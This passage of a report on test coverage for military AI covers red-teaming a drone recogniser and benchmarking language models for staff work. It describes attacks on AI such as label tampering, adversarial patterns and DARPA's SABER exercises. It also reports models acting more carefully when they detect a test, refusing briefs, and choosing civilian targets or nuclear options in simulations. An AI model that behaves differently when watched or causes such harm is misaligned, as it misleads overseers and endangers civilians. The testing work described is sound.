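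With the drone recogniser, a red team could do either of two jobs. It could attack the system by any means open to an enemy, including tampering with the training data or breaking into the drone's software. Or it could look for realistic conditions in which the recogniser fails and which its tests left out. Some failures count as both:

| Failure | Successful attack? | Gap in the tests? |
|---|---|---|
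| Someone alters the training labels | Yes | No |
| A pattern designed against this network hides a truck | Yes | Only if an enemy could realistically use it |
| The recogniser misses tanks under camouflage nets in snow | Yes, if the enemy hides them there | Yes |
| The recogniser calls a tractor in a dust cloud a tank | No | Yes |

A red team that only simulates attacks would probably never report the tractor, because no enemy gains much from it, even though the farmer could die. The methods below are mainly for finding gaps in the tests.

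### Asking experts for scenarios

The cheapest method needs only the mission, the current list of conditions, past incident reports and people with different experience. For the drone, the group might be a crew member, a vehicle mechanic, a camouflage specialist and an engineer who knows the network. They should write down their ideas separately before they meet, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest.

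Each scenario should include a prediction that a test could prove wrong, such as "The recogniser will miss more than half of the trucks driving on dry tracks." Testers can work out from this what to film and which results would confirm or refute the prediction. "Dust might be a problem" is too vague to test. The group then ranks the scenarios by how likely they are and how much harm a failure would do.

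Red-teaming can identify conditions that appear in no dataset, but only if a participant thinks of them. Experts can also be confidently wrong about which conditions are hard for a network, so the scenarios they propose need to be tested before anyone concludes that the network fails in them.

### Looking for a common condition among errors

Slice discovery starts from the errors instead. Testers give a program the test images, the correct labels and the network's answers, and it groups errors that look alike. A person then looks at each group and tries to name the condition its images share, such as vehicles beside barns.

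A group made up only of errors can be misleading. If the recogniser finds 90 of 100 tanks parked beside barns, the ten it missed, viewed alone, will look like strong evidence that barns confuse it. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that reduces this problem for object detectors. It groups the misses and false alarms by the appearance of the object and its surroundings, then adds similar objects that the detector got right before calculating precision and recall.

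*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where a network was failing. Two slice-discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, had chosen some of the sets, and the others contained random errors. The researchers then found more photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

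They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct than the rest. Three students saw each group of photographs, and for 75% of the groups the programs chose, at least one student's description differed from the others'. The researchers also checked the descriptions on photographs from the same test set as the groups, so some of the errors that suggested a description may also have helped to confirm it. Testers should therefore check a suspected condition on new images before acting on it.

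Newer programs also propose the conditions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause errors.
2. A second model describes a sample of the images, and the language model lists features that recur in them.
3. The second model gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition.
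4. The program keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

To test the program, Zhang and colleagues collected errors that several detectors had made on about 12,000 public images. Three researchers defined 21 types of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours working out which errors belonged to each. On average, 73% of the ten examples the program ranked highest for each type were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The program produced 102 conditions that matched 90% of the known types, while the earlier method produced 3,666 that matched 71%.

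Real errors would be harder to sort, because Zhang and colleagues removed every error that didn't belong to one of their types, and a test of the drone recogniser would contain many errors with no obvious pattern. The same language model also proposed the conditions and judged whether they matched the known types.

Slice discovery can find a pattern that no expert suspected, but only among the images it receives. The dataset had too few cars largely hidden by trees for the program to produce a conclusive result, and a drone unit would care about that condition in particular. Grouping errors cannot reveal a problem with smoke if the test set contains no smoke.

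### Degrading images step by step

NRTK (2026), the Natural Robustness Toolkit, is free software that alters existing images to imitate missing conditions. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office helped fund it. The toolkit can add haze, blur, vibration or water drops on the lens, and can simulate a different camera from physical properties such as focal length, aperture and pixel size. The tester supplies images, a network and a range of severities, and gets a curve showing how performance changes with severity.

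RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, demonstrate the method on one drone photograph. In the clear image, their network detected 18 vehicles and five people. They added haze at 30 strengths, from 0 to 2.7 on the toolkit's scale, and measured how well the network's detections still matched its original ones. The score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at about 2.5. The network had already stopped detecting small objects at about 1.0.

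One photograph can show how the method works but not how a network performs in haze. The score also treats the network's answers on the clear image as the truth, so a vehicle the network missed there never counts as an error. RichardWebster and Veenhuis attribute part of the result to thicker haze near the horizon, but their published code doesn't supply the distances the toolkit needs to vary the haze that way.

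Artificial weather may also affect a network differently from real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares networks' performance on altered images with their performance on real images of bad conditions:

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

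Artificial scores account for about 75% of the variation in real scores for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night, based on the squared correlations. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the two tests rank networks in the same order, since every network might still score 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow.

The artificial snow worked well even though it didn't look real to a person. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) have proposed a way to assess how realistic added fog, rain, snow and darkness are, but the snow result suggests that testers should also compare the network's scores on real and altered images.

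NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) calls the toolkit's results "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them to predict performance in the field. In February 2026 the developers were still comparing the toolkit's effects with real degraded images. The default settings assume ordinary colour images, so they don't suit a thermal camera. Applying two effects one after the other may also not match what happens when both occur together. If the drone recogniser's performance dropped sharply in light artificial haze, that would be a good reason to film on a hazy day, but a steady score would be only weak evidence that it can cope with real haze.

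### Searching a simulator for the edge of good performance

Elliott (2022), the Pentagon's head of AI testing, acknowledged in the presentation *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system may operate. In a simulator, they can use earlier results to choose which conditions to test next. This adaptive search needs a range for each factor and a pass mark, and it maps where performance drops below that mark.

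When only one factor varies, testers can find the edge between passing and failing by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose the recogniser passes at a visibility of 10,200 metres and fails at 200. They test 5,200 metres next. If it passes there, the edge is lower, so they test 2,700. Ten runs locate the edge to within about 10 metres, while testing every 10 metres would take about 1,000 runs.

With several factors, a statistical model predicts the accuracy m at each untried setting and the uncertainty s of that prediction. For a pass mark of 85%, one common rule picks the setting with the highest value of

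1.96 × s − |m − 85|.

This favours settings that are uncertain, close to the pass mark or both:

| Setting | Predicted accuracy (m) | Uncertainty (s) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog, low flight | 95% | 8 points | 5.7 |
| Light fog, high flight | 86% | 3 points | 4.9 |
| Thick fog, high flight | 60% | 10 points | −5.4 |

The search would try light fog at low height next. The model predicts a pass by a wide margin there, but has little evidence for it. After each run, the search updates the model's predictions and chooses the next condition to test.

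The halving search works best if performance changes smoothly. A recogniser might pass at 5,200 and 2,700 metres but fail at 4,000 because of how haze scatters low sunlight, and the search would never test 4,000. Testers should therefore set aside part of the budget for settings chosen at random. They also need enough scenes at each setting. With 100 scenes and a true accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is enough to direct the search to the wrong part of the range.

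A search can also find failures caused by faults in the simulator, such as trucks that sink halfway into the ground. Testers should look at the failing scenes and restage a few outdoors. The search can vary only what the simulator includes, so it will not find failures caused by smoke if the simulator has no smoke.

### Field trials with an opposing force

In a field trial, soldiers play the enemy and try to defeat the system with camouflage, decoys and movement. This is the most expensive method, but people who want to win will try things that no simulator includes. Organisers need to put a position tracker on every vehicle and decoy to be able to count the vehicles that both the recogniser and its crew missed.

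To measure a disguise's effect, testers can film the same vehicle in the same place with and without it, in similar weather. At 12 sites, for example, the recogniser might find 11 uncovered tanks but only five under nets, with every tank found under a net also found without one. The nets would then have turned a detection into a miss at six sites. If nets made no difference, six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. For decoys, testers should record how many the recogniser marks as vehicles and how many of those the crew then accepts, because a crew may catch the recogniser's errors.

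After these planned comparisons, the opposing force should be free to improvise. Free play is more likely to reveal something new but is less suitable for measuring it, because the soldiers will repeat whatever works. The trial also has the limits of any exercise, such as the use of friendly equipment and a single landscape.

The US research agency DARPA has a programme called SABER for red-teaming military AI in the field. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the system, so the results might not carry over to real operations. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, by the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), sets out plans for two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground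 vehicle and one with a drone. Each includes four experiments in which the red team combines physical, electronic and cyber methods with attacks on the AI itself. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment will last at least seven days and the red team will get different amounts of information about the system, so that DARPA can see how much that information matters.

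The programme scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its speed without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If the attack cuts the speed from 10 to 6 km/h, P is 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and T and C both at 0.4, R is 2. If the team halves its time and cost, R rises to 2.5. That 25% gain would beat the 20% target for the third experiment, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Someone deciding whether to field the vehicle should therefore ask for the speeds and the conditions as well as R.

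SABER is mainly about attacks, so it may miss failures that no enemy causes. But the two jobs overlap here too. Bastian's slides use camouflage and a decoy as examples of possible attacks on a target recogniser. DARPA says the programme won't cover making the tested systems more robust, although the red team will share what it learns with their developers.

DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results yet. It was still awarding contracts in 2026, including one worth $3.9 million to BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), which also develops the Natural Robustness Toolkit, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, so some findings may stay secret.

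### Turning a finding into a stratum and a repeat test

Once a red team finds that the recogniser misses vehicles in smoke, testers repeat the failure on new images and then define the condition clearly enough for two annotators to agree on it, for example as "none", "thin" or "thick". Adding smoke to the six factors raises the number of pairs from 273 to 351 and of full combinations from 4,608 to 13,824. Testers also have to label the existing 20,000 frames for smoke.

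Next, crews film vehicles in smoke. Developers train on some of the flights, and testers keep the rest as a new stratum. After retraining, testers score the recogniser on flights that neither the developers nor the red team has used. They also retest the old strata, because filling one gap can make others worse, as it did in Shaya's radar experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair a detector without new images. Using their program, they had found that it often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. The detector's average precision for bicycles, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, was 27.2. Further training on all the bicycle images raised it to 28.6, and giving extra weight to images with partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6. But these scores cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the partly hidden ones.

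Generated images are another shortcut, though they may be more useful for testing a model than for training it to fix a weakness. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that networks trained only on artificial fog did not convincingly beat networks trained on clear images when tested on real fog. By contrast, when Hashemi and colleagues added generated night images to a test set that had too few, the test identified the better model, as a test with full coverage would have done. Testers could likewise use a stratum of generated smoke images to compare versions of the recogniser until they have real footage.

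### Why a count of failures isn't a failure rate

A red team that tries 1,000 scenes and finds 200 failures has not shown that the system fails 20% of the time. The team went looking for hard cases. If 180 of the failures involve smoke, and smoke occurs in 2% of encounters, the count says little about ordinary use. Testers would need a random sample from each stratum. If the recogniser errs on 60% of vehicles in smoke and 10% elsewhere, its expected error rate is

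0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 10 = 11%.

The count also depends on how long the team worked and how it counted repeats. The 180 failures might come from one smoke plume filmed for a few seconds. A supplier that reports 50 failures may have a better system than one that reports five, if it spent ten times as long searching. Reports should list the distinct conditions that caused failures, the hours spent and the number of scenes tried.

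### What an empty search is worth

If a team finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness that existed. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30% chance that the recogniser has a serious untested weakness. If the team would find such a weakness 80% of the time, an empty search reduces the chance to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%.

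Organisers can estimate how well a red team finds faults by planting some. They might train a copy of the recogniser without any images of trucks on paving, confirm that it fails there, and see whether a team that doesn't know about the fault discovers it. Finding eight of ten planted faults is some reason to trust the team. But organisers can plant only faults they have thought of, and the team will probably find a smaller share of the others.

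Testers can make a more exact claim by running the recogniser in simulator settings chosen at random. If it passes in all of 300 such settings, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 1% of the settings the simulator can produce. The failure rate in real encounters could be much higher, because the enemy may operate mostly in the conditions where the recogniser fails.

Comparing the ideas of two independent teams gives a rough idea of how many scenarios both missed. If one team lists 20 realistic scenarios, the other lists 15, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is

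20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Two red teams working separately can estimate how many scenarios they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios, the other lists 15, and six appear on both lists. Multiplying 20 by 15 and dividing by six gives an estimated total of 50. The teams have listed 29 different scenarios, which would leave about 21 that neither thought of. If ten scenarios appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and only five would be missing. The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to imagine. In practice both teams will think of fog and darkness, and these shared ideas make the estimate too low.

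It therefore helps if the teams start from different material. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the conditions the language model proposed from general knowledge overlapped by only 14% with those drawn from the images. The general-knowledge conditions alone scored 62% on the top-ten measure and the image-based ones 21%, but together they scored 73%. For the drone recogniser, one team could work from the mission and threat reports while another works only from field footage and the recogniser's errors.

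## Test coverage for language models and decision aids

Armed forces also use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise reports, draft plans and suggest courses of action. A developer trains such a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, then trains it further to follow instructions. As with the drone recogniser, a test supports claims only about the conditions it included, but several of the methods for assessing image recognisers don't work for language models.

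Auditors can seldom inspect a language model's training data. The drone recogniser came with 20,000 frames and a record for each, but a language model's developer rarely publishes the trillions of words used to train it. Specialist military models have the same problem. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, describe in detail the 8,119 public US military and government documents they collected to train a defence model, but they started from Qwen3-8B, a general model whose developer has not released its training data.

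Auditors can still probe a model from outside. They can ask about events from successive months to estimate its knowledge cutoff, or about military equipment in different regions to find gaps in its knowledge. If they give it the opening of a document and it continues word for word, the document was probably in the training data. If it can't, the document may still have been there, because models don't memorize most of their training text.

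Language models are also harder to test because their inputs and outputs are open-ended. The recogniser chooses one of eight vehicle types, but a user can type anything into a chatbot, and two quite different summaries of a report can both be good. Suppliers often replace language models, so a test result may soon apply only to a model that is no longer in use.

### Guidance since the 2024 manual

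The Department of Defense's December 2024 operational testing manual is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. It expressly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature, but no such update appears to have come out yet. The department's February 2025 developmental testing guidebook also leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions.

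Other guidance covers part of the gap. Two days after the manual took effect, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released assessments and tools for leaders of generative AI projects, according to its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that NIST has drafted civilian guidance on automated benchmarks for language models.

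The Pentagon has meanwhile pushed for speed. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the strategy also set up a board that can waive testing requirements that aren't in law. Kane and Chaudhry object that a presidential memorandum in June called for reliable AI without naming an office to ensure it or funding the work. CDAO officials did tell the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that one of their divisions was responsible for assessment, testing and monitoring. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found gaps in its workforce and in its collaboration with the rest of the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

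### Listing tasks and sampling prompts

Testers can't list every possible prompt, but they can list the kinds of work a model will do:

| Factor | Example values |
|---|---|
| Task (6) | Summarise, translate, answer a question, compare reports, draft an order, suggest courses of action |
| User (3) | Analyst, planner, commander |
| Language (3) | English, Russian, Arabic |
| Region (4) | Europe, Middle East, East Asia, Africa |
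| Document type (5) | Patrol report, intercepted message, news article, legal annex, table of forces |

These values give 1,080 full combinations and 173 pairs. Every pair of task and document type needs its own prompt, so covering all the pairs takes at least 30 prompts. As with images, one prompt per combination isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

The best source of prompts is real staff work. A random sample from the logs of a system in use will contain common requests in about the right proportions, but it will omit tasks that users gave up on because the model did them badly and tasks they haven't tried yet. The tasks staff use the model for can also change quickly. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said that staff had to run every product through AI at least once before presenting it. An order like that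 brings in tasks and users missing from earlier logs.

If there are no logs, testers can ask staff to write prompts. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Scale AI, a data company, planned to build withheld test sets for the Pentagon with help from people inside the department.

Filtering questions can unbalance a test set. Park and colleagues took 150 passages for each of eight tasks, four about military doctrine and four about defence news. A language model wrote questions about them, and another model removed questions that were unclear, unsupported or too easy. News accounted for 51% of the original 8,163 questions but only 33% of the final 973 multiple-choice questions. Questions that required an analytical assessment fell from 1,113 to 69. An overall score on the final set therefore mostly reflects knowledge of doctrine.

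Some lists come from rules instead of tasks. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 models on 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. Its 12 categories average about 43 prompts each. Even if a model made no mistakes on 43 prompts, testers could say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in that category was below about 7%.

### A grid for summaries of intelligence reports

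Suppose a headquarters wants a model to summarise packets of five reports about the same place. Testers choose two factors: whether the reports agree, and whether any are in Russian. Before running the model, they write down what each summary must contain. If two reports conflict, the summary must give both versions and point out the conflict. If one is out of date, it must rely on the newer one.

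The testers prepare 60 packets for each combination and estimate from past work how common each one is:

| Reports | Language | Share of real packets | Correct summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | English only | 60% | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Agree | Some Russian | 20% | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Conflict | English only | 8% | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Conflict | Some Russian | 4% | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| One out of date | English only | 6% | 42 of 60 (70%) |
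| One out of date | Some Russian | 2% | 30 of 60 (50%) |

When the results are weighted by these shares, the model is right about 87% of the time. If the testers had used only packets in which the reports agree, they would have estimated 94%. When reports conflict, which is when a commander most needs a careful summary, the model is right only 53% of the time.

Testers can make conflicting packets by changing one fact. They take five reports that say a bridge is standing and edit one to say that it has collapsed, so they know exactly which conflict the summary should mention. If they use the same 60 situations for every row of the table, a difference in subject matter can't explain the lower scores. But real conflicts are often less obvious. Two patrols may count the same column at different hours and spell the village differently. The test should therefore include some conflicts that analysts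 found in real reports.

### Grading answers that have no single correct label

Testers can grade longer products against a checklist instead of a single correct answer. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does this for mission analysis, in which a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, including unconfirmed reports and figures that don't match. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail checklist items, most of which describe something a good brief should contain, while the rest describe specific mistakes.

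The best of 20 models got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the results depended on where the answer was:

| Where the answer was | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

At least 60% of the failures were omissions. A reader who checked only whether each sentence in a brief was true would miss them. The study included no briefs written by people, so it can't show whether a human staff would do better.

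Another language model graded the briefs. To check it, four trained planners graded a sample of 190 verdicts, though they often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.42). The model judge agreed with the planners' majority view on 78% of the verdicts that had one. It was less reliable on the most serious mistakes, which the planners found in 9% of those verdicts and the judge in 45%. Confusing wording probably explains part of this difference, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected 13 items before the main test. Even so, their count of omissions is more trustworthy than their count of mistakes.

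Using several model judges doesn't solve the problem, because they can share the same errors. In the MA-Bench study, judges from three companies agreed with one another more than the planners did, and two of them matched the planners' majority view less well than the third. *WARBENCH* (2026), another test of military decisions, also uses three model judges, which apply checklists from experts in military law. Testers should have people grade a sample from every stratum, particularly for serious mistakes.

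Some models also refused the task. A content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four out of five for another. Discarding these refusals would have raised the model's average, even though a staff facing the first crisis would have had no brief. Testers should count refusals as failures in the stratum where they occur.

### Repeated runs, rewording and changes of country

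A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so testers need to repeat each prompt, whereas an image recogniser normally gives the same answer each time for the same image. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They put each prompt to each model five times, with the options in random order. In crises that might escalate, all five answers matched for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

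One run can easily miss such behaviour. A model that recommends a nuclear option in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of never doing so in five runs. But repeating a prompt doesn't add a new scenario, so Jensen and colleagues were right to base their uncertainty estimates on the number of scenarios rather than on the about 380,000 answers they collected.

The results also varied with the country a model was advising. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. A test that always put the United States in the decision-maker's role would have missed most of this behaviour. The difference may reflect countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. For example, a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers examined mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons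 first.

An earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about topics such as military intervention and alliances. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, whereas in the nuclear study the United States had the lowest share of nuclear options. Both results can be right because the models and questions differed, but testers shouldn't assume that a pattern in one kind of decision will hold in another.

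Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but did not rise significantly for the other five models. Fixed options can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. In a small check, the models rejected all the listed options in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed cooperation with conditions each time.

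For the intelligence summaries, testers could word each request in three ways and run each version five times. Suppose the model flags conflicts in 60% of runs. It may flag the same 60% of conflicts every time, or flag each conflict 60% of the time. Extra runs wouldn't help in the first case, but in the second, running it three times and reading all the summaries would catch about 94% of conflicts.

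### Tasks with several steps

An agent is a model that works through a task by using other software, such as a database or a messaging system. Its errors can add up over the steps of a task. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time.

Testers should therefore vary the tools as well as the request. Suppose an agent uses a report database, a map and a message service, and each can work properly, fail or return old information. That makes 27 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones cover every pair of conditions for any two tools. Testers can run these on copies of the tools, so that mistaken orders don't reach real units, and check what the agent did at each step, because the final report could read well even if the agent had sent a message to the wrong unit.

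Long tasks can also bring out behaviour that single prompts don't. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choosing actions over several turns. All three models chose some civilian targets, with averages ranging from 0.9 strikes per simulation for Gemini to about 3.5 for Llama. A score measuring how much civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Testers who looked only at the opening decisions would have underestimated the harm.

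These models are now old, and 90 runs are too few to draw firm conclusions about regions. An even split would give ten runs for each model in each region. If a model broke a rule in three of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 11% to 60%.

### Red-teaming chatbots for military medicine

The Pentagon's CDAO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence also recruited more than 200 volunteers, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system, to look for problems in three well-known language models. The volunteers tested the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, using fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases, including some related to patients' demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact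 the military’s healthcare’* (2025).

Clinicians were a good choice because they know which mistakes could hurt a patient. But the number of findings isn't a failure rate, and CDAO didn't say how many findings came from each model or task. The office also kept the models' names secret to prevent bias in the evaluation, so a hospital can't tell whether its own chatbot was tested. Invented patient notes may be tidier than real ones, which can contain copied text, gaps and contradictions.

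The findings are more useful as the start of a test set. CDAO planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. Such a benchmark would need cases from each demographic group, including cases that revealed no problems in the exercise, because otherwise it would mainly test for the weaknesses of three models from 2024.

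### Contamination and test awareness

Contamination, the language-model version of leakage, occurs when test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data. Suppose a model was trained on 30% of a benchmark's questions and gets 95% of those right but 60% of the others. It will score 70.5%, and people outside the company that built it may not know why. Park and colleagues kept the source passages for their benchmark out of their own training data. But the passages came from public documents and news, so the Qwen model they started from may already have been trained on them.

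Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoided this by writing new documents that had never been online. They published everything, including the checklists, so that others could verify their work, but developers of later models could include these files in their training data, deliberately or not. The 2025 foreign-policy benchmark withheld its full dataset so that it could be used to test newer models, which makes its results harder to check. An army can publish its method and a few examples but keep most of the questions secret. It can also write some new questions of similar difficulty for each round. If a model does much better on the old questions, contamination is a likely reason.

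Test awareness is harder to deal with. A model may detect that it is being tested from signs such as an invented country, an exercise heading or a demand to answer with a single letter. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the score will be too high. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise the style of a test it hasn't seen.

Testers can measure how known signs of a test affect a model. They might prepare 100 packets containing conflicting information, each in two versions, one with exercise markings and one that looks like ordinary staff traffic. If the model points out the conflict in 80 of the marked packets but only 65 of the unmarked ones, the markings are affecting its behaviour. Testers can also search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Replaying real requests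 from the logs removes most of the artificial signs, but testers should still compare the results with a sample of the model's actual work.

### Claude in the 2026 Iran campaign

The best-known military use of a language model so far was in the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude helped the command generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that US forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a similar figure for the first day, but for targets that US and Israeli forces had struck. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a senior Pentagon official said that US forces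 had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Little is publicly known about how anyone tested Claude for this work. Maven also contains image recognisers, and the 2024 manual covers those but not Claude. The public accounts include no test set, error rate or list of approved tasks. They also don't make clear how much Claude did, which matters because summarising reports about a target would call for a different test from proposing the target. The department may have run classified tests.

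The campaign isn't a substitute for a test. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but a count of strikes doesn't show how many targets were wrong or how many important ones the systems missed. Targets based on out-of-date reports are an obvious group to test separately. If 2% of 1,000 targets proposed in a day relied on an old report about who was using a building, that would be 20 targets. Testers would also need to include the people who review the proposals. Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day.

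Testing Claude would now reveal little about Maven. After Anthropic insisted on contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and moved to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Those impressions are useful, but a user can like a fluent summary without noticing that it left out a conflict between two reports.

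By then more than 100,000 people were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). With so many users and such frequent model changes, testers need a set of prompts they can rerun within days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly proposes testing throughout a model's life. For the intelligence summaries, testers could run the same 360 packets through the old and new models and compare each row of the grid. A new model might raise the overall score from 87% to 90% by doing better when reports agree, but still miss more of the conflicts than the old one.

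## What an audit is worth when the adversary adapts

Rerunning a fixed set of tests shows how a new version of a model differs from the old one. It doesn't show how the battlefield has changed since testers collected the data. A difference between the data in a system's tests and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. Three kinds are worth separating because they need different repairs:

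| Change | What stays the same | Example for the drone recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Different conditions (covariate shift) | What each image means | Snow rises from 5% to 40% of encounters |
| Different mix of targets (label shift) | How each type of vehicle looks | The enemy withdraws its tanks and sends trucks |
| Changed meaning (concept shift) | The images themselves | The enemy sets out dummy tanks that look just like real ones |

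Here x is an image and y is its correct answer. Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), label shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y), and concept shift changes P(y | x).

Testers can often correct for different conditions or a different mix by reweighting the old scores, as in the winter campaign. The definition of covariate shift in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) requires every field input to lie within the range of the test inputs. Reweighting therefore can't correct for smoke if no test image shows it.

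Reweighting doesn't help with dummy tanks, because the old labels are wrong for the new images. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the correct label as a probability, which suits this case because an object that looks like a tank might be real 99% of the time before the dummies arrive and 60% afterwards.

### How far the error can rise

A simple bound limits the damage from all three changes together. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two datasets in the share of any set of cases:

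d = max over A of |P_test(A) − P_field(A)|

A case here is an image together with its correct answer, and A can be any set of cases. One such set contains everything the recogniser gets wrong. If that set makes up 5% of the test data and d is 0.2, it can make up at most 25% of the field data:

field error ≤ test error + d = 5% + 20% = 25%.

The error reaches 25% only if the enemy replaces cases the recogniser always gets right with cases it always gets wrong. In the winter campaign, snow's share rises by 35 percentage points, so d is 0.35 if nothing else changes. Adding this to the test error of 6.8% gives a limit of 41.8%. The expected error is only 26.4%, because the recogniser still gets 40% of the snow images right.

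*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a looser version that treats images and labels separately. It adds two terms to the test error. One is the distance between the two sets of images, on a scale twice as large, and the other is how much the labelling differs. With perfect dummies, the image distance could be zero while the labelling term was large.

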